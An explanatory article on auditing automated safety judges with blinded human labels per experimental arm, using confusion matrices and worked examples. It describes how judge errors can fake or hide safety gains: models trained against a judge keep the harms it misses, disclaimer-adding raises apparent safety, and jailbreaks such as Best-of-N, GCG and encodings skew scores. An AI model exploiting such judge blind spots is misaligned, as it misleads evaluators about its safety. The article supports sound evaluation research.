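# Blinded human audits that measure an automated safety judge's errors separately in each experimental condition

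## What is a blinded audit of a safety judge by experimental condition?

Researchers who study the safety of language models often use an automated judge to classify each response in an experiment as harmful or not. In a blinded audit of the judge by experimental condition, people label a sample of responses from every condition without knowing which condition each response came from. The researchers then compare the human labels with the judge's to estimate how often the judge errs in each condition. Separate estimates matter because a judge that errs more often in one condition than in another can distort the measured difference between them.

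### The experiment and its judge

In the usual experiment, researchers send the same prompts, many of them requests for help with something dangerous or illegal, to a model and to a changed version of it, such as one with extra safety training or a new filter. Each condition is called an *arm*, as in clinical trials. The unchanged model is the baseline arm, and the changed one is the treated arm. Some experiments change the prompts instead, for example by rewording them to get past the model's refusals. The judge then decides whether to *flag* each response as harmful. The headline result is usually the share of responses flagged in one arm minus the share flagged in the other.

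Some judges are classifiers trained to judge safety, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Others are general-purpose language models given a prompt that defines harm. When a judge outputs a score, researchers have to choose a threshold for counting a response as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well judges hold up when attackers try to break a model's safeguards, used one judge that scores responses between 0 and 1, and counted everything above 0.5 as harmful.

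Researchers use automated judges mainly because human review is expensive. One attack in that study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at each prompt. Over the study's 100 prompts, that is up to a million responses from a single model, far more than a research group could pay people to read.

Automated safety judges disagree with one another. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models the same six yes-or-no questions about each response in a shared set, including whether it was safe. The six models gave broadly similar answers about safety on prompts about violence and crime. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most responses as unsafe, unlike the other five. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was wrong.

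Measuring a judge's errors requires human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels for 6,642 responses and found that four published judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. The result is this poor partly because the researchers gave annotators only responses that a first judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that a judge classifies easily. Accuracy over all the responses in an experimental condition would probably be higher. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the high agreement that developers tend to report when they test a judge on a fixed, ready-made set of examples.

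### Setting the judge's labels against human ones

The label that people give to a response is the *reference label*, and it depends on a chosen rule for what counts as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had annotators rate responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and treated 3 and above as harmful. Annotators rated whether the model complied with the request, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. A judge whose prompt defines harm as *usable* instructions would often disagree with these labels, and each such disagreement would count as the judge's error. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Trevethan, 2017) explains that in medical screening, sensitivity and specificity, the two basic measures of a test's errors, describe the test relative to a reference standard. People make mistakes too, but the definitions below treat the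 reference label as correct.

Suppose annotators label 100 responses from one experimental condition, and the researchers compare those labels with the judge's in a two-by-two table called a *confusion matrix*. The counts here are invented to illustrate the calculations.

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: flagged** | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| **Judge: unflagged** | 4 | 72 | 76 |
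| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The bottom row shows that 20 of the 100 responses are truly harmful, so the *prevalence* is 20%. The judge flagged 16 of those 20, so its *sensitivity* is 16/20, or 80%, and the other four are *misses*. It left 72 of the 80 harmless responses unflagged, so its *specificity* is 72/80, or 90%, and the other eight are *false alarms*. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one column, while *precision* is calculated from the row of flagged responses. The judge flagged 24 responses, of which 16 were truly harmful, so its precision is 16/24, or about 67%.

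Sensitivity uses only the harmful responses and specificity only the harmless ones, so neither depends on how many of each an arm contains. Precision, however, is lower in an arm where harm is rarer, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same, because false alarms make up more of what it flags. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore the natural way to describe the judge itself. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by these two numbers and estimates them from a *calibration set*, a collection of items that both people and the judge have labelled.

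The judge reported 24% harmful where the truth was 20%. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, write out the relation for medical diagnoses, and it carries over unchanged:

share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Here the expected share of positive results is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.24. Goldstein and colleagues also give a case in which the errors cancel. With a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 90% and a true prevalence of 25%, the expected share of positive results is exactly 25%, even though the test misclassifies many patients. A plausible total is therefore no evidence that a judge works, so an audit has to compare the judge's labels with human labels response by response.

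Researchers often want a single number for the whole table. The simplest is *raw agreement*, the share of responses on which judge and people give the same label: (16 + 72)/100, or 88%. Some of that agreement would occur even if both sides assigned labels at random, and *Cohen's kappa* discounts it. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula as

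kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the annotators would agree if each kept its overall rate of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. The judge flags 24% of responses and the annotators call 20% harmful, so by chance both would choose "harmful" 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of the time and "harmless" 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8% of the time, for a total of 65.6%. Observed agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.656)/(1 − 0.656), or about 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret through disagreement. In the table, the judge and the annotators disagree on 12% of responses, about a third of the 34.4% expected by chance.

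Kappa treats the judge and the annotators as two raters on an equal footing. Exchange their labels and the value stays the same. *Youden's J*, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, takes the reference label as the truth:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For the table, J is 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70. J also equals the percentage of harmful responses the judge flags minus the percentage of harmless ones it flags, which here is 80% − 10%. A judge that flagged 30% of both kinds would have a J of zero, and its labels would carry no information about harm.

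### Equal and differential error

A second arm raises the question of whether the judge's error rates are the same in both arms. Suppose the invented table describes the baseline arm and the treatment halves the harm, so that 100 responses from the treated arm contain 10 harmful ones and 90 harmless ones. If the judge flags 8 of the 10 harmful responses and 9 of the 90 harmless ones, its sensitivity is still 80% and its specificity still 90%, which is *equal error*. Precision drops from 67% to 47% (8 of 17 flagged responses), but only because harm is rarer. A researcher who checked only flagged responses might wrongly conclude that the judge had got worse.

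Suppose instead that the 10 harmful responses in the treated arm give partial help with warnings, and that the judge flags only 5 of them. Specificity stays at 90%, but sensitivity is 50% in the treated arm and 80% in the baseline arm. This is *differential error*, which means that sensitivity, specificity, or both differ between the arms.

A safety judge's error rates can differ between experimental arms even if the judge isn't told which arm it is reading, because the responses change while the program and its threshold stay the same. Goldstein and colleagues note the same thing in medicine, where error can differ between treatment groups even if the person recording the outcome doesn't know the treatment. One cause they name is splitting a graded quantity into two classes, as a judge does when it labels responses harmless or harmful. If most harmful responses in the baseline arm are full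 compliance and most in the treated arm are just above the line between harmless and harmful, the treated arm is harder to judge correctly.

The distinction has several names. Epidemiologists call error that is equal across groups *nondifferential misclassification*. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which deals with release decisions based on automated scores, uses the terms arm-homogeneous and arm-dependent judge error. It shows that arm-homogeneous error only rescales a measured effect, while arm-dependent error can reverse its sign. For judges that give graded scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) distinguishes constant bias, which shifts scores by the same amount in every group, from differential bias, which shifts them by different amounts. Constant bias cancels when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

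Medical researchers are wary of assuming that error rates are equal across conditions, which is the assumption that would let an auditor measure the judge only once. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, make this assumption in their own formulas but add that anyone applying the formulas to a real study should justify it. Goldstein and colleagues go further. Because validation samples tend to be small, researchers can seldom be sure that the error rates are equal, so they regard differential error as the most defensible default. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) takes much the same position on language-model judges, that applying one set of error rates to every model under comparison needs separate justification.

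### The three parts of the audit

The audit measures the safety judge's error rates in each experimental condition instead of assuming they match. The researchers sample within each condition, hide the condition from the annotators, and report one confusion matrix per condition.

Sampling within each arm means choosing one sample size for the baseline and another for the treated model, then drawing the two samples separately. A single draw from the combined responses could leave one arm with too few truly harmful responses to estimate the judge's sensitivity there. Total sample size is a poor guide because only harmful responses count towards sensitivity. In the invented example above, the treated arm has 100 labels, but its sensitivity is estimated from only 10 responses. Each sample needs both flagged and unflagged responses, since a miss is a harmful response that the judge didn't flag.

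The researchers then hide which arm each answer came from, which is called *blinding*. They remove model names, file labels and the judge's verdicts, and shuffle the two samples into one list for the annotators. An annotator who knew that a borderline answer came from the safety-trained model might give it the benefit of the doubt. The reference labels would then favour the treated model, and the judge's error rates would appear to differ between the arms because of the annotators' bias. Annotators who saw the judge's verdicts might also be swayed by them, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

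Once the labels are in, the researchers match each response to its arm and fill in a separate two-by-two table for each arm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting the estimated sensitivity, specificity and J, plus the difference in J when comparing models, all with confidence intervals. A large difference in J is a strong warning against using shared error rates. In the invented example of differential error, J is 0.70 in the baseline arm and 0.40 in the treated arm. Error rates can still differ when the difference in J is near zero. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity in one arm, and the reverse in the other, has a J of 0.70 in both, but it flags harmless responses twice as often in the first. Readers can see this from the four counts for each arm, and can also use the counts to compute other measures.

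### Where the method comes from

Sensitivity and specificity come from diagnostic testing, and the audit by arm is modeled on validation studies in epidemiology. Researchers who work from insurance or hospital databases often identify an illness by billing codes. Because these codes are prone to error, the researchers check them against better evidence in a sample of patients, which Ii and colleagues call an outcome validation study. Goldstein and colleagues set out a regression that estimates the sensitivity and specificity of such a code for each treatment group, the same estimates that a confusion matrix for each arm provides. Barron published a correction for error that is equal across groups in 1977, and Greenland and Kleinbaum later extended it to error that differs between them (Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi, 2013, *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*). *Validating the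 Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies this approach to language-model judges to determine whether a judge's error preserves, inflates or reverses one stated comparison.

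## How can a judge's errors create or hide a safety effect?

The expected share of flagged responses in an arm, as in the previous section, is the harmful responses that the judge catches plus its false alarms:

share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence makes it easier to read:

share flagged = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × J

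The flagged share rises in a straight line with the prevalence of harm. In an arm with no harm, it equals the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity), and each extra percentage point of prevalence adds J points, where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. For a judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the flagged share is 10% when nothing is harmful and 80% when everything is. The effect on a comparison between arms depends on whether the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.

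### When the errors are equal

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms, the false-alarm rate cancels when researchers subtract one flagged share from the other:

measured difference = J × true difference

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* derives this for two models that share one judge. In the previous section's example of equal error, J is 0.70, so the true fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 7. The expected difference keeps its sign as long as J is positive. If J is zero, the expected difference is zero regardless of the true difference. If J is negative, meaning the judge flags harmless responses more often than harmful ones, the expected difference has the wrong sign.

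Many safety papers report a relative reduction ("attacks succeed half as often"), and judge errors don't shrink ratios by J. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) describes a hypothetical trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of controls truly respond, a ratio of 2. If the measure's only errors are misses, the observed ratio stays at 2 however many there are, because misses remove the same fraction of true responders from both groups. False alarms lower the ratio because they add more to the group with fewer true responders. With perfect sensitivity and 95% specificity, the ratio falls to 1.88.

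The distortion is far larger when one group has very few true cases. Cappelleri and Chambers re-analysed a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) in which 48% of treated men and 14% of men on placebo scored in the normal range on a questionnaire. An earlier validation study had put the questionnaire's sensitivity at 97% and its specificity at 88%. Correcting for those errors changes the shares to 43% and 2%, which raises the ratio from about 3.5 to about 19 but the difference only from 34 points to about 40 (arithmetic). The ratio of 19 is uncertain because it depends on an estimated 2.6 responders in the placebo group. A safety-trained model with very little harm left also has few true cases, so false alarms could hide most of its relative improvement.

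Equal error is therefore conservative, but only on average and for yes-or-no labels. Cappelleri and Chambers note that it can exaggerate an effect when the outcome has more than two classes, which would apply to a judge that sorts responses into safe, borderline and harmful.

### What equal error costs in statistical power

A smaller measured difference is harder to tell from chance. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, calculated how much this would matter in a hospital trial of 2,512 patients. For half of the patients, clinicians received an emailed prompt to discuss goals of care, meaning what the patient values and which treatments they would want. The outcome was whether anyone had documented such a discussion within 30 days. The researchers considered using a trained text classifier to identify these discussions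 instead of paying people to read 44,324 clinical notes.

The researchers calculated the smallest true difference that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting under each of three ways of measuring the outcome. It was 5.4 percentage points with error-free labels and 7.6 points with the classifier alone, which had 82.5% sensitivity and 89.2% specificity. It was 5.7 points if people checked the passages that the classifier marked as likely, with its threshold lowered so that it missed less. This last figure used an estimated sensitivity of 92.6% and an assumed specificity of 100%. The researchers chose this third option, and the checking took 34.3 hours. They estimated that reading each patient's notes as far as the first documented discussion would have taken about 2,000 hours.

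Shrinkage by J accounts for nearly all of the loss of power from using the classifier. Its J is 0.717, so shrinkage alone would raise the detectable difference from 5.4 points to about 7.5 (5.4 / 0.717). The required sample size grows roughly with 1/J², so a trial that relied on the classifier alone would need about twice as many patients to detect the original 5.4 points (arithmetic). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* finds the same 1/J² factor in the sampling variance of a corrected difference between two language models.

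These power calculations assume equal error across trial arms. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier might work less well for some groups of patients, but think this is less likely to bias a randomised trial because randomisation spreads them evenly over the arms. That is a good argument for traits such as age or ethnicity, but it doesn't cover changes that the treatment itself makes to the text. The emailed prompts could have changed how clinicians wrote up their conversations, much as safety training changes a model's responses.

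### An invented experiment with unequal errors

Suppose researchers send 2,000 harmful requests to a baseline model and the same 2,000 to a safety-trained version, and collect one response to each. The training has made the model more cautious in tone. It refuses somewhat more often, but many of its remaining harmful responses open with a warning and then give much of what the user asked for. The judge easily recognises open compliance and often misses the hedged kind. The experiment is invented, so the true label of every response is known:

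| | Baseline: harmful | Baseline: harmless | Baseline: total | Treated: harmful | Treated: harmless | Treated: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 570 | 70 | 640 | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| **Unflagged** | 30 | 1,330 | 1,360 | 200 | 1,440 | 1,640 |
| **Total** | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The rates follow by arithmetic:

| | Baseline | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 30% | 25% |
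| Share flagged | 32% | 18% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 96% |
| J | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The judge's figures show a fall of 14 points, from 32% to 18%, but the true fall is 5 points, from 30% to 25%. The relative reduction is 44% by the judge's figures and 17% by the true ones.

The judge's errors account for the other 9 points. In the baseline arm, the judge makes 70 false alarms and 30 misses, so it overstates harm by 40 responses, or 2 points. In the treated arm, it makes 60 false alarms and 200 misses, so it understates harm by 140 responses, or 7 points. Both errors make the treatment look more effective than it is, so they add together.

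A second calculation separates the shrinkage that equal error would cause from the part that arises because the error rates differ. Imagine that the judge had kept its baseline error rates when it read the treated arm. It would then have flagged 5% + 25% × 0.90 = 27.5% of the treated responses, and the measured fall would have been 4.5 points, which is J times the true fall. In fact it flagged 18%, and the remaining 9.5 points come entirely from the change in its error rates. In general:

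measured fall = baseline J × true fall
 + treated prevalence × (baseline sensitivity − treated sensitivity)
 + (1 − treated prevalence) × (baseline false-alarm rate − treated false-alarm rate)

For the invented experiment this gives:

0.90 × 5 + 0.25 × 35 + 0.75 × 1 = 4.5 + 8.75 + 0.75 = 14 points

The loss of sensitivity accounts for 8.75 of the 14 points, more than the true effect and the change in specificity combined. The split depends somewhat on which arm's error rates the calculation starts from. If it starts from the treated arm's rates instead, the true effect accounts for 2.8 points and the changes in sensitivity and specificity account for 11.2. Either way, the total is 14 points, and most of it comes from changes in the judge's errors.

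The usual confidence interval does not reveal this error because it accounts only for sampling error in the flagged share. If the two arms are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the measured fall runs from about 11 to 17 points (arithmetic), which excludes the true value of 5. Ten times as many responses would narrow the interval to about 13 to 15 points without moving its center closer to the true value.

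### Effects from nothing, and effects that vanish

In another version of the invented experiment, the safety training has no effect on the amount of harm. Both arms are 30% harmful, and the judge's specificity is 95% in both. The training still changes the tone, so the judge's sensitivity is 95% in the baseline arm but 60% in the treated arm. The judge flags 28.5% + 3.5% = 32% of baseline responses and 18% + 3.5% = 21.5% of treated ones. The measured harm rate therefore falls by 10.5 points, although the true rate is the same in both arms. A developer who trained a model only to add disclaimers could publish this fall as a safety improvement.

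A judge's errors can also hide a real effect. Suppose the true prevalences are again 30% and 25% and specificity is 95% in both arms, but the baseline model's harmful responses are now the harder ones to spot, so the judge catches 80% of harm in the baseline arm and 95% in the treated arm. It then flags 27.5% of responses in each arm, and the measured effect is zero. The training has removed 100 harmful responses, but the number the judge catches falls only from 480 to 475, because almost all of the reduction is in responses it misses. If baseline sensitivity were 70%, the flagged share would rise from 24.5% in the baseline arm to 27.5% in the treated arm, and a treatment that reduces harm would appear to increase it.

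Which error rate matters more depends on how common harm is. When the true effect is zero, the formula reduces to prevalence times the gap in sensitivity, plus the harmless share times the gap in false-alarm rate. At 30% prevalence, a 35-point gap in sensitivity creates the 10.5 points above. At 2% prevalence, which is more typical of a well-defended model, the same gap creates only 0.7 points, while a one-point gap in false-alarm rate creates almost a full point (arithmetic). When harm is rare, a difference in false alarms that would look negligible in a table of judge accuracy can therefore badly distort an experiment's result.

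### Why equal accuracy doesn't help

A judge can be equally accurate in both arms and still create a false difference between them, so checking for equal accuracy is not a sufficient safeguard. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show this in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, where they write the same formula for attack success rates, the share of attempts to get past a model's safeguards that a judge counts as successful. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%.

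These figures imply that the judge has 76% sensitivity and 84% specificity on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second. J is 0.60 for both, so the two lines are parallel, but the second starts 14 points higher because the judge raises more false alarms there. That difference in false alarms accounts for the whole measured gap between two equally safe systems.

Even highly accurate labels can still distort a comparison, as a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows. Yang and Wang generated 10,000 imaginary patient records. About half of the patients were on a new antibiotic, which raised the chance of an adverse event. Three simulated annotators labelled each record for whether the event had occurred. Yang and Wang ran the same logistic regression on each annotator's labels to estimate the drug's effect as a change in the logarithm of the odds. They had set the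 true effect at 1.0, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Simulated annotator | Overall accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of events in the treated group, 1% in the control group | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of events in the treated group, 30% in the control group | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The first annotator makes equal errors, and its estimate shrinks towards zero as expected. Its J works out to 0.70, but the estimate is 0.62, because only a plain difference in shares shrinks by exactly J. The other two annotators are right far more often, yet their estimates are further from the true effect, one too low and the other too high. The first annotator's estimate is only slightly closer than the third's (an error of 0.38 against 0.43), and Yang and Wang chose the error rates to illustrate this problem, so the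 simulation doesn't show how often real annotators behave this way. It does show that an annotator can be at least 90% accurate and still produce an estimate that is barely more than a third of the true effect.

Missing harmful events in the treated group makes a treatment appear safer than it is, whether the treatment is a drug or safety training. Yang and Wang's drug increases harm, so these misses make its effect look too small. Safety training is supposed to decrease harm, so the same misses make its effect look too large.

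Yang and Wang also re-analysed two published studies, replacing the original human labels with labels from eight language models. In a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils, the effect on pupils' writing was 0.44 with human graders' scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. Differential error could explain the smaller effects, but so might ordinary noise in the scores, and Yang and Wang did not measure the models' errors separately by arm. The second study found that news reports on Russian state television credit officials for good economic news more than they blame them for bad news. That finding changed sign with labels from two of the eight models.

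### Reversal and cancellation with real judges

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* includes a case where judge errors reversed a comparison between two models. Two judges graded the reasoning that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave on exam questions with known answers, so the judges' errors could be counted. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Each judge accepted about 75% of Gemma's correct responses and at least 97% of Qwen's. The raw scores alone would not have revealed the reversal. These judges were weak at the task, which required them to assess reasoning with the final answer removed, and their J on Gemma's responses was below 0.2. A good safety judge should therefore distort a comparison less.

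Errors can also cancel in a comparison, as they can within a single arm. On law questions, one of the same judges put Gemma ahead by 2.5 points, close to the true lead of 2.6, but the paper points out that this match was luck. The judge scored the two models at about 72% and 70%, when their true accuracy was 33% and 31%. Its J was under 0.2 for both, so if its error rates had been the same for both models, the measured lead would have shrunk to less than half a point (arithmetic).

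### Many attempts at each prompt

So far this section has counted single responses, but some attacks try the same request many times, and researchers count the prompt as broken if any attempt succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack in effect had 392 attempts at each prompt and the other had one. They calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

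The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a judge has 99% specificity and the model never produces anything harmful, the judge wrongly counts 1% of prompts as broken with one attempt per prompt. With 392 attempts, it wrongly counts 98%, if its false alarms are independent. In practice they probably cluster on certain prompts, which would lower the figure. Even so, a judge with the same error rates on every response can have very different error rates per prompt in two arms if one arm had more attempts. In such an experiment, the formula must use per-prompt prevalence, sensitivity and specificity.

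## Do judges' error rates really differ between conditions?

Judges' error rates can differ between conditions by more than 20 percentage points. It is less certain how often they differ that much between a baseline model and a treated one, because most studies with human labels compare different models, attacks or writing styles rather than the same model before and after safety training.

Each of the judge's error rates is an average over many kinds of response, so a treatment that changes the mix can change the error rate even if the judge treats each kind the same way in both arms. Suppose that in the invented experiment the judge flags every harmful response that complies openly and half of those that hedge. If 540 of the baseline's 600 harmful responses are open and 60 are hedged, the judge flags 540 + 30 = 570 of them, or 95%. If the safety training leaves 100 open and 400 hedged,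 the judge flags 100 + 200 = 300 of 500, or 60%. These are the two sensitivities in the earlier table.

A treatment can shift the mix of responses by changing how the model writes or which kinds of harm remain. The mix can also shift because researchers used the judge, or a closely related one, to produce the treated arm. The harmful responses that remain are then the ones the judge is most likely to miss.

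### When the treatment changes the style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested style on its own. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed on at least 99% of responses in every style. Any large change in a judge's verdicts must therefore come from the style. The story version had the largest effect:

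| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False-alarm rate, original | False-alarm rate, story | Flagged out of 100, original | Flagged out of 100, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% | 55 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% | 30 | 17 |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% | 55 | 47 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% | 54 | 58 |

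The last two columns are calculated from the error rates. If a treated model told stories, the baseline didn't, and both were equally harmful, the HarmBench classifier would show a 16-point fall in harm. LLaMA Guard 3 would show a 4-point rise on the same responses.

With only 50 harmful responses, each one changes a miss rate by two percentage points. The HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise comes from 12 responses, and LLaMA Guard 3's fall comes from one. The other two styles had smaller effects. Bullet points changed no judge's miss rate by more than 2 points, and the news style had a large effect only on the HarmBench classifier, whose miss rate doubled to 24%. These results show that style alone can change a judge's error rates, but they are a poor guide to how much a typical treatment would change them, because safety training is unlikely to turn a model's answers into stories.

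Some safety treatments change the text much more. Circuit breaking, for example, defends a model by training it to produce incoherent text when someone tries to get harmful content out of it. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the weaknesses of safety evaluations, cites a finding by Hughes and colleagues that judges raise more false alarms on models with circuit breakers than on baseline models. This is the closest result in this section to a comparison between a baseline and a treated arm. The extra false alarms make the defence look weaker than it is.

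Changing the prompts in an experiment can also change the style of the responses. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) lead the model to answer in code or in an encoding such as Base64. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) describes a judge with a separate stage for decoding such responses. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, still had to leave one of its twelve attacks out of the results because of a limitation in the judge. Three of the eight models it tested also appeared safer under attack than when asked plainly. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have failed to understand the disguised responses. The results do not show which explanation is correct.

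### When the treatment changes which harms remain

Judges find some kinds of harm harder to recognise than others. The best current figures come from Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on how easily attackers can jailbreak leading models. Its judge is GPT-5.4-mini, which scores each response for compliance, for relevance to the request and for how much of the expected harmful content it contains. A response counts as a successful jailbreak only if it passes a threshold on all three. FAR.AI's own red-teamers labelled 600 responses by hand, and the judge missed these shares of the harmful ones:

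| Domain | Harmful responses | Missed by the judge | Miss rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 60 | 20 | 33.3% (22.7–45.9) |
| Explosives | 52 | 14 | 26.9% (16.8–40.3) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 48 | 11 | 22.9% (13.3–36.5) |
| Chemical | 42 | 8 | 19.0% (10.0–33.3) |
| Cyber | 44 | 5 | 11.4% (5.0–24.0) |

Suppose half of a baseline model's harmful responses are cyber and half are biological. At these rates, the judge would miss about 22% of them. If a new safeguard stops most of the cyber responses, so that nine in ten of the remaining harmful responses are biological, the judge would miss about 31%. Its sensitivity would be 9 points lower in the safeguard arm, even though it is the same within each domain. Researchers with enough labels can check for this pattern by comparing the arms within each domain.

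The gap between biological and cyber harm may be partly chance, since those two are the highest and lowest of five domains. A single test for any difference among the five gives a p-value of about 0.11 (arithmetic), so the evidence of a difference is suggestive but not strong.

If the gap is real, it matters for FAR.AI's own results. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal when the judge finds that it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. If the judge misses a third of biological successes, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average, below the threshold. The misses probably cluster on certain attacks, because ten jailbreaks did reach the threshold for biology on Grok 4.3. None did on its successor, Grok 4.5, but this is weak evidence that the newer model is safer in biology if the judge misses so many successes there.

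*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that accuracy varied with the subject of the request. Its four judges averaged 70% accuracy on the easiest 41 requests and less than 60% across all 100. The researchers chose those 41 based on the judges' accuracy on the same data, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat.

### When the judge helped to produce the treated arm

If developers train a model to avoid responses that a judge flags, and then use the same judge to measure the result, the training removes the harmful responses the judge detects and leaves the ones it misses. In the invented experiment, the judge catches 570 of the baseline's 600 harmful responses and misses 30. If training against that judge removes 90% of the responses it catches and none of those it misses, 57 + 30 = 87 harmful responses remain, and the judge's sensitivity drops from 95% to 57/87, or 66%. If the training removed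 everything the judge catches, 30 harmful responses would remain and its sensitivity would be zero. This can happen without the model learning to deceive anyone, because removing mostly the responses the judge catches is enough to lower its sensitivity.

Measuring the result with a different judge helps only if the second judge makes different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this by taking the responses that three of its judges all got wrong and measuring the fourth judge's accuracy on them. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on these responses, and another's fell from 59% to 30%. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, accuracy would have stayed about the same. A model trained against one of these judges could therefore also get inflated safety scores from the others.

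In experiments on attacks, the selection tends to favour false alarms, because an attack that keeps whatever the judge flags also keeps the responses it flags by mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared the automated attack GCG with a variant that uses a judge's score to guide its search. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one 64% of the time for the original attack and 48% for the variant, where 50% is chance. This is consistent with the mechanism but doesn't establish it, because the comparison covers one judge and one model, and these were the highest and lowest figures among five attacks.

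The same study tried to correct attack success rates for false alarms by multiplying each rate by the judge's precision. In its main example, Best-of-N, the attack that makes thousands of attempts, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction was large because the first judge's precision was low. Of the 6,642 responses that it had flagged and people then labelled, 1,437 were harmful, which is 22%. (The paper prints 78% for the harmful share, but this doesn't fit its own counts, and it also gives the total once as 6,442, although its two batches of labels add up to 6,642.)

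Multiplying the number of flagged responses by precision removes false alarms but cannot add back the harmful responses the judge missed. In the invented experiment, it turns the baseline's 640 flagged responses into 570 and the treated arm's 360 into 300. The corrected harm rates are 28.5% and 15%, a fall of 13.5 points. The uncorrected fall was 14 points and the true fall is 5, so the correction barely helps. *A Coin Flip for Safety* could not have corrected for the first judge's misses, because people labelled only the responses that judge had flagged.

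### Differences between models and attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* has the most human labels of these studies. It covers five attacks on four models, and the researchers drew equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing. Accuracy is therefore the average of sensitivity and specificity, and Youden's J equals 2 × accuracy − 1. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without any attack, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate on those from Gemma 3 27B. Calculated from these accuracies, J is about −0.10 and 0.16, respectively.

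Each pairing has about 137 responses on average, so the 13-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error (arithmetic). It is also one of many gaps the researchers could have singled out. Averaged over judges and attacks, the differences between models were smaller, and the smaller models' responses were only slightly harder to judge.

A clearer case involves two well-known models. Guan and colleagues had compared OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests, using an automated judge, and had also published a human check. Beyer and colleagues put the two sets of results side by side, reading the judge's figures off a chart:

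| | Harmful according to the judge | Harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.1% | 10% |
| o1 | 12.5% | 8% |
| Difference | 8.6 points | 2 points |

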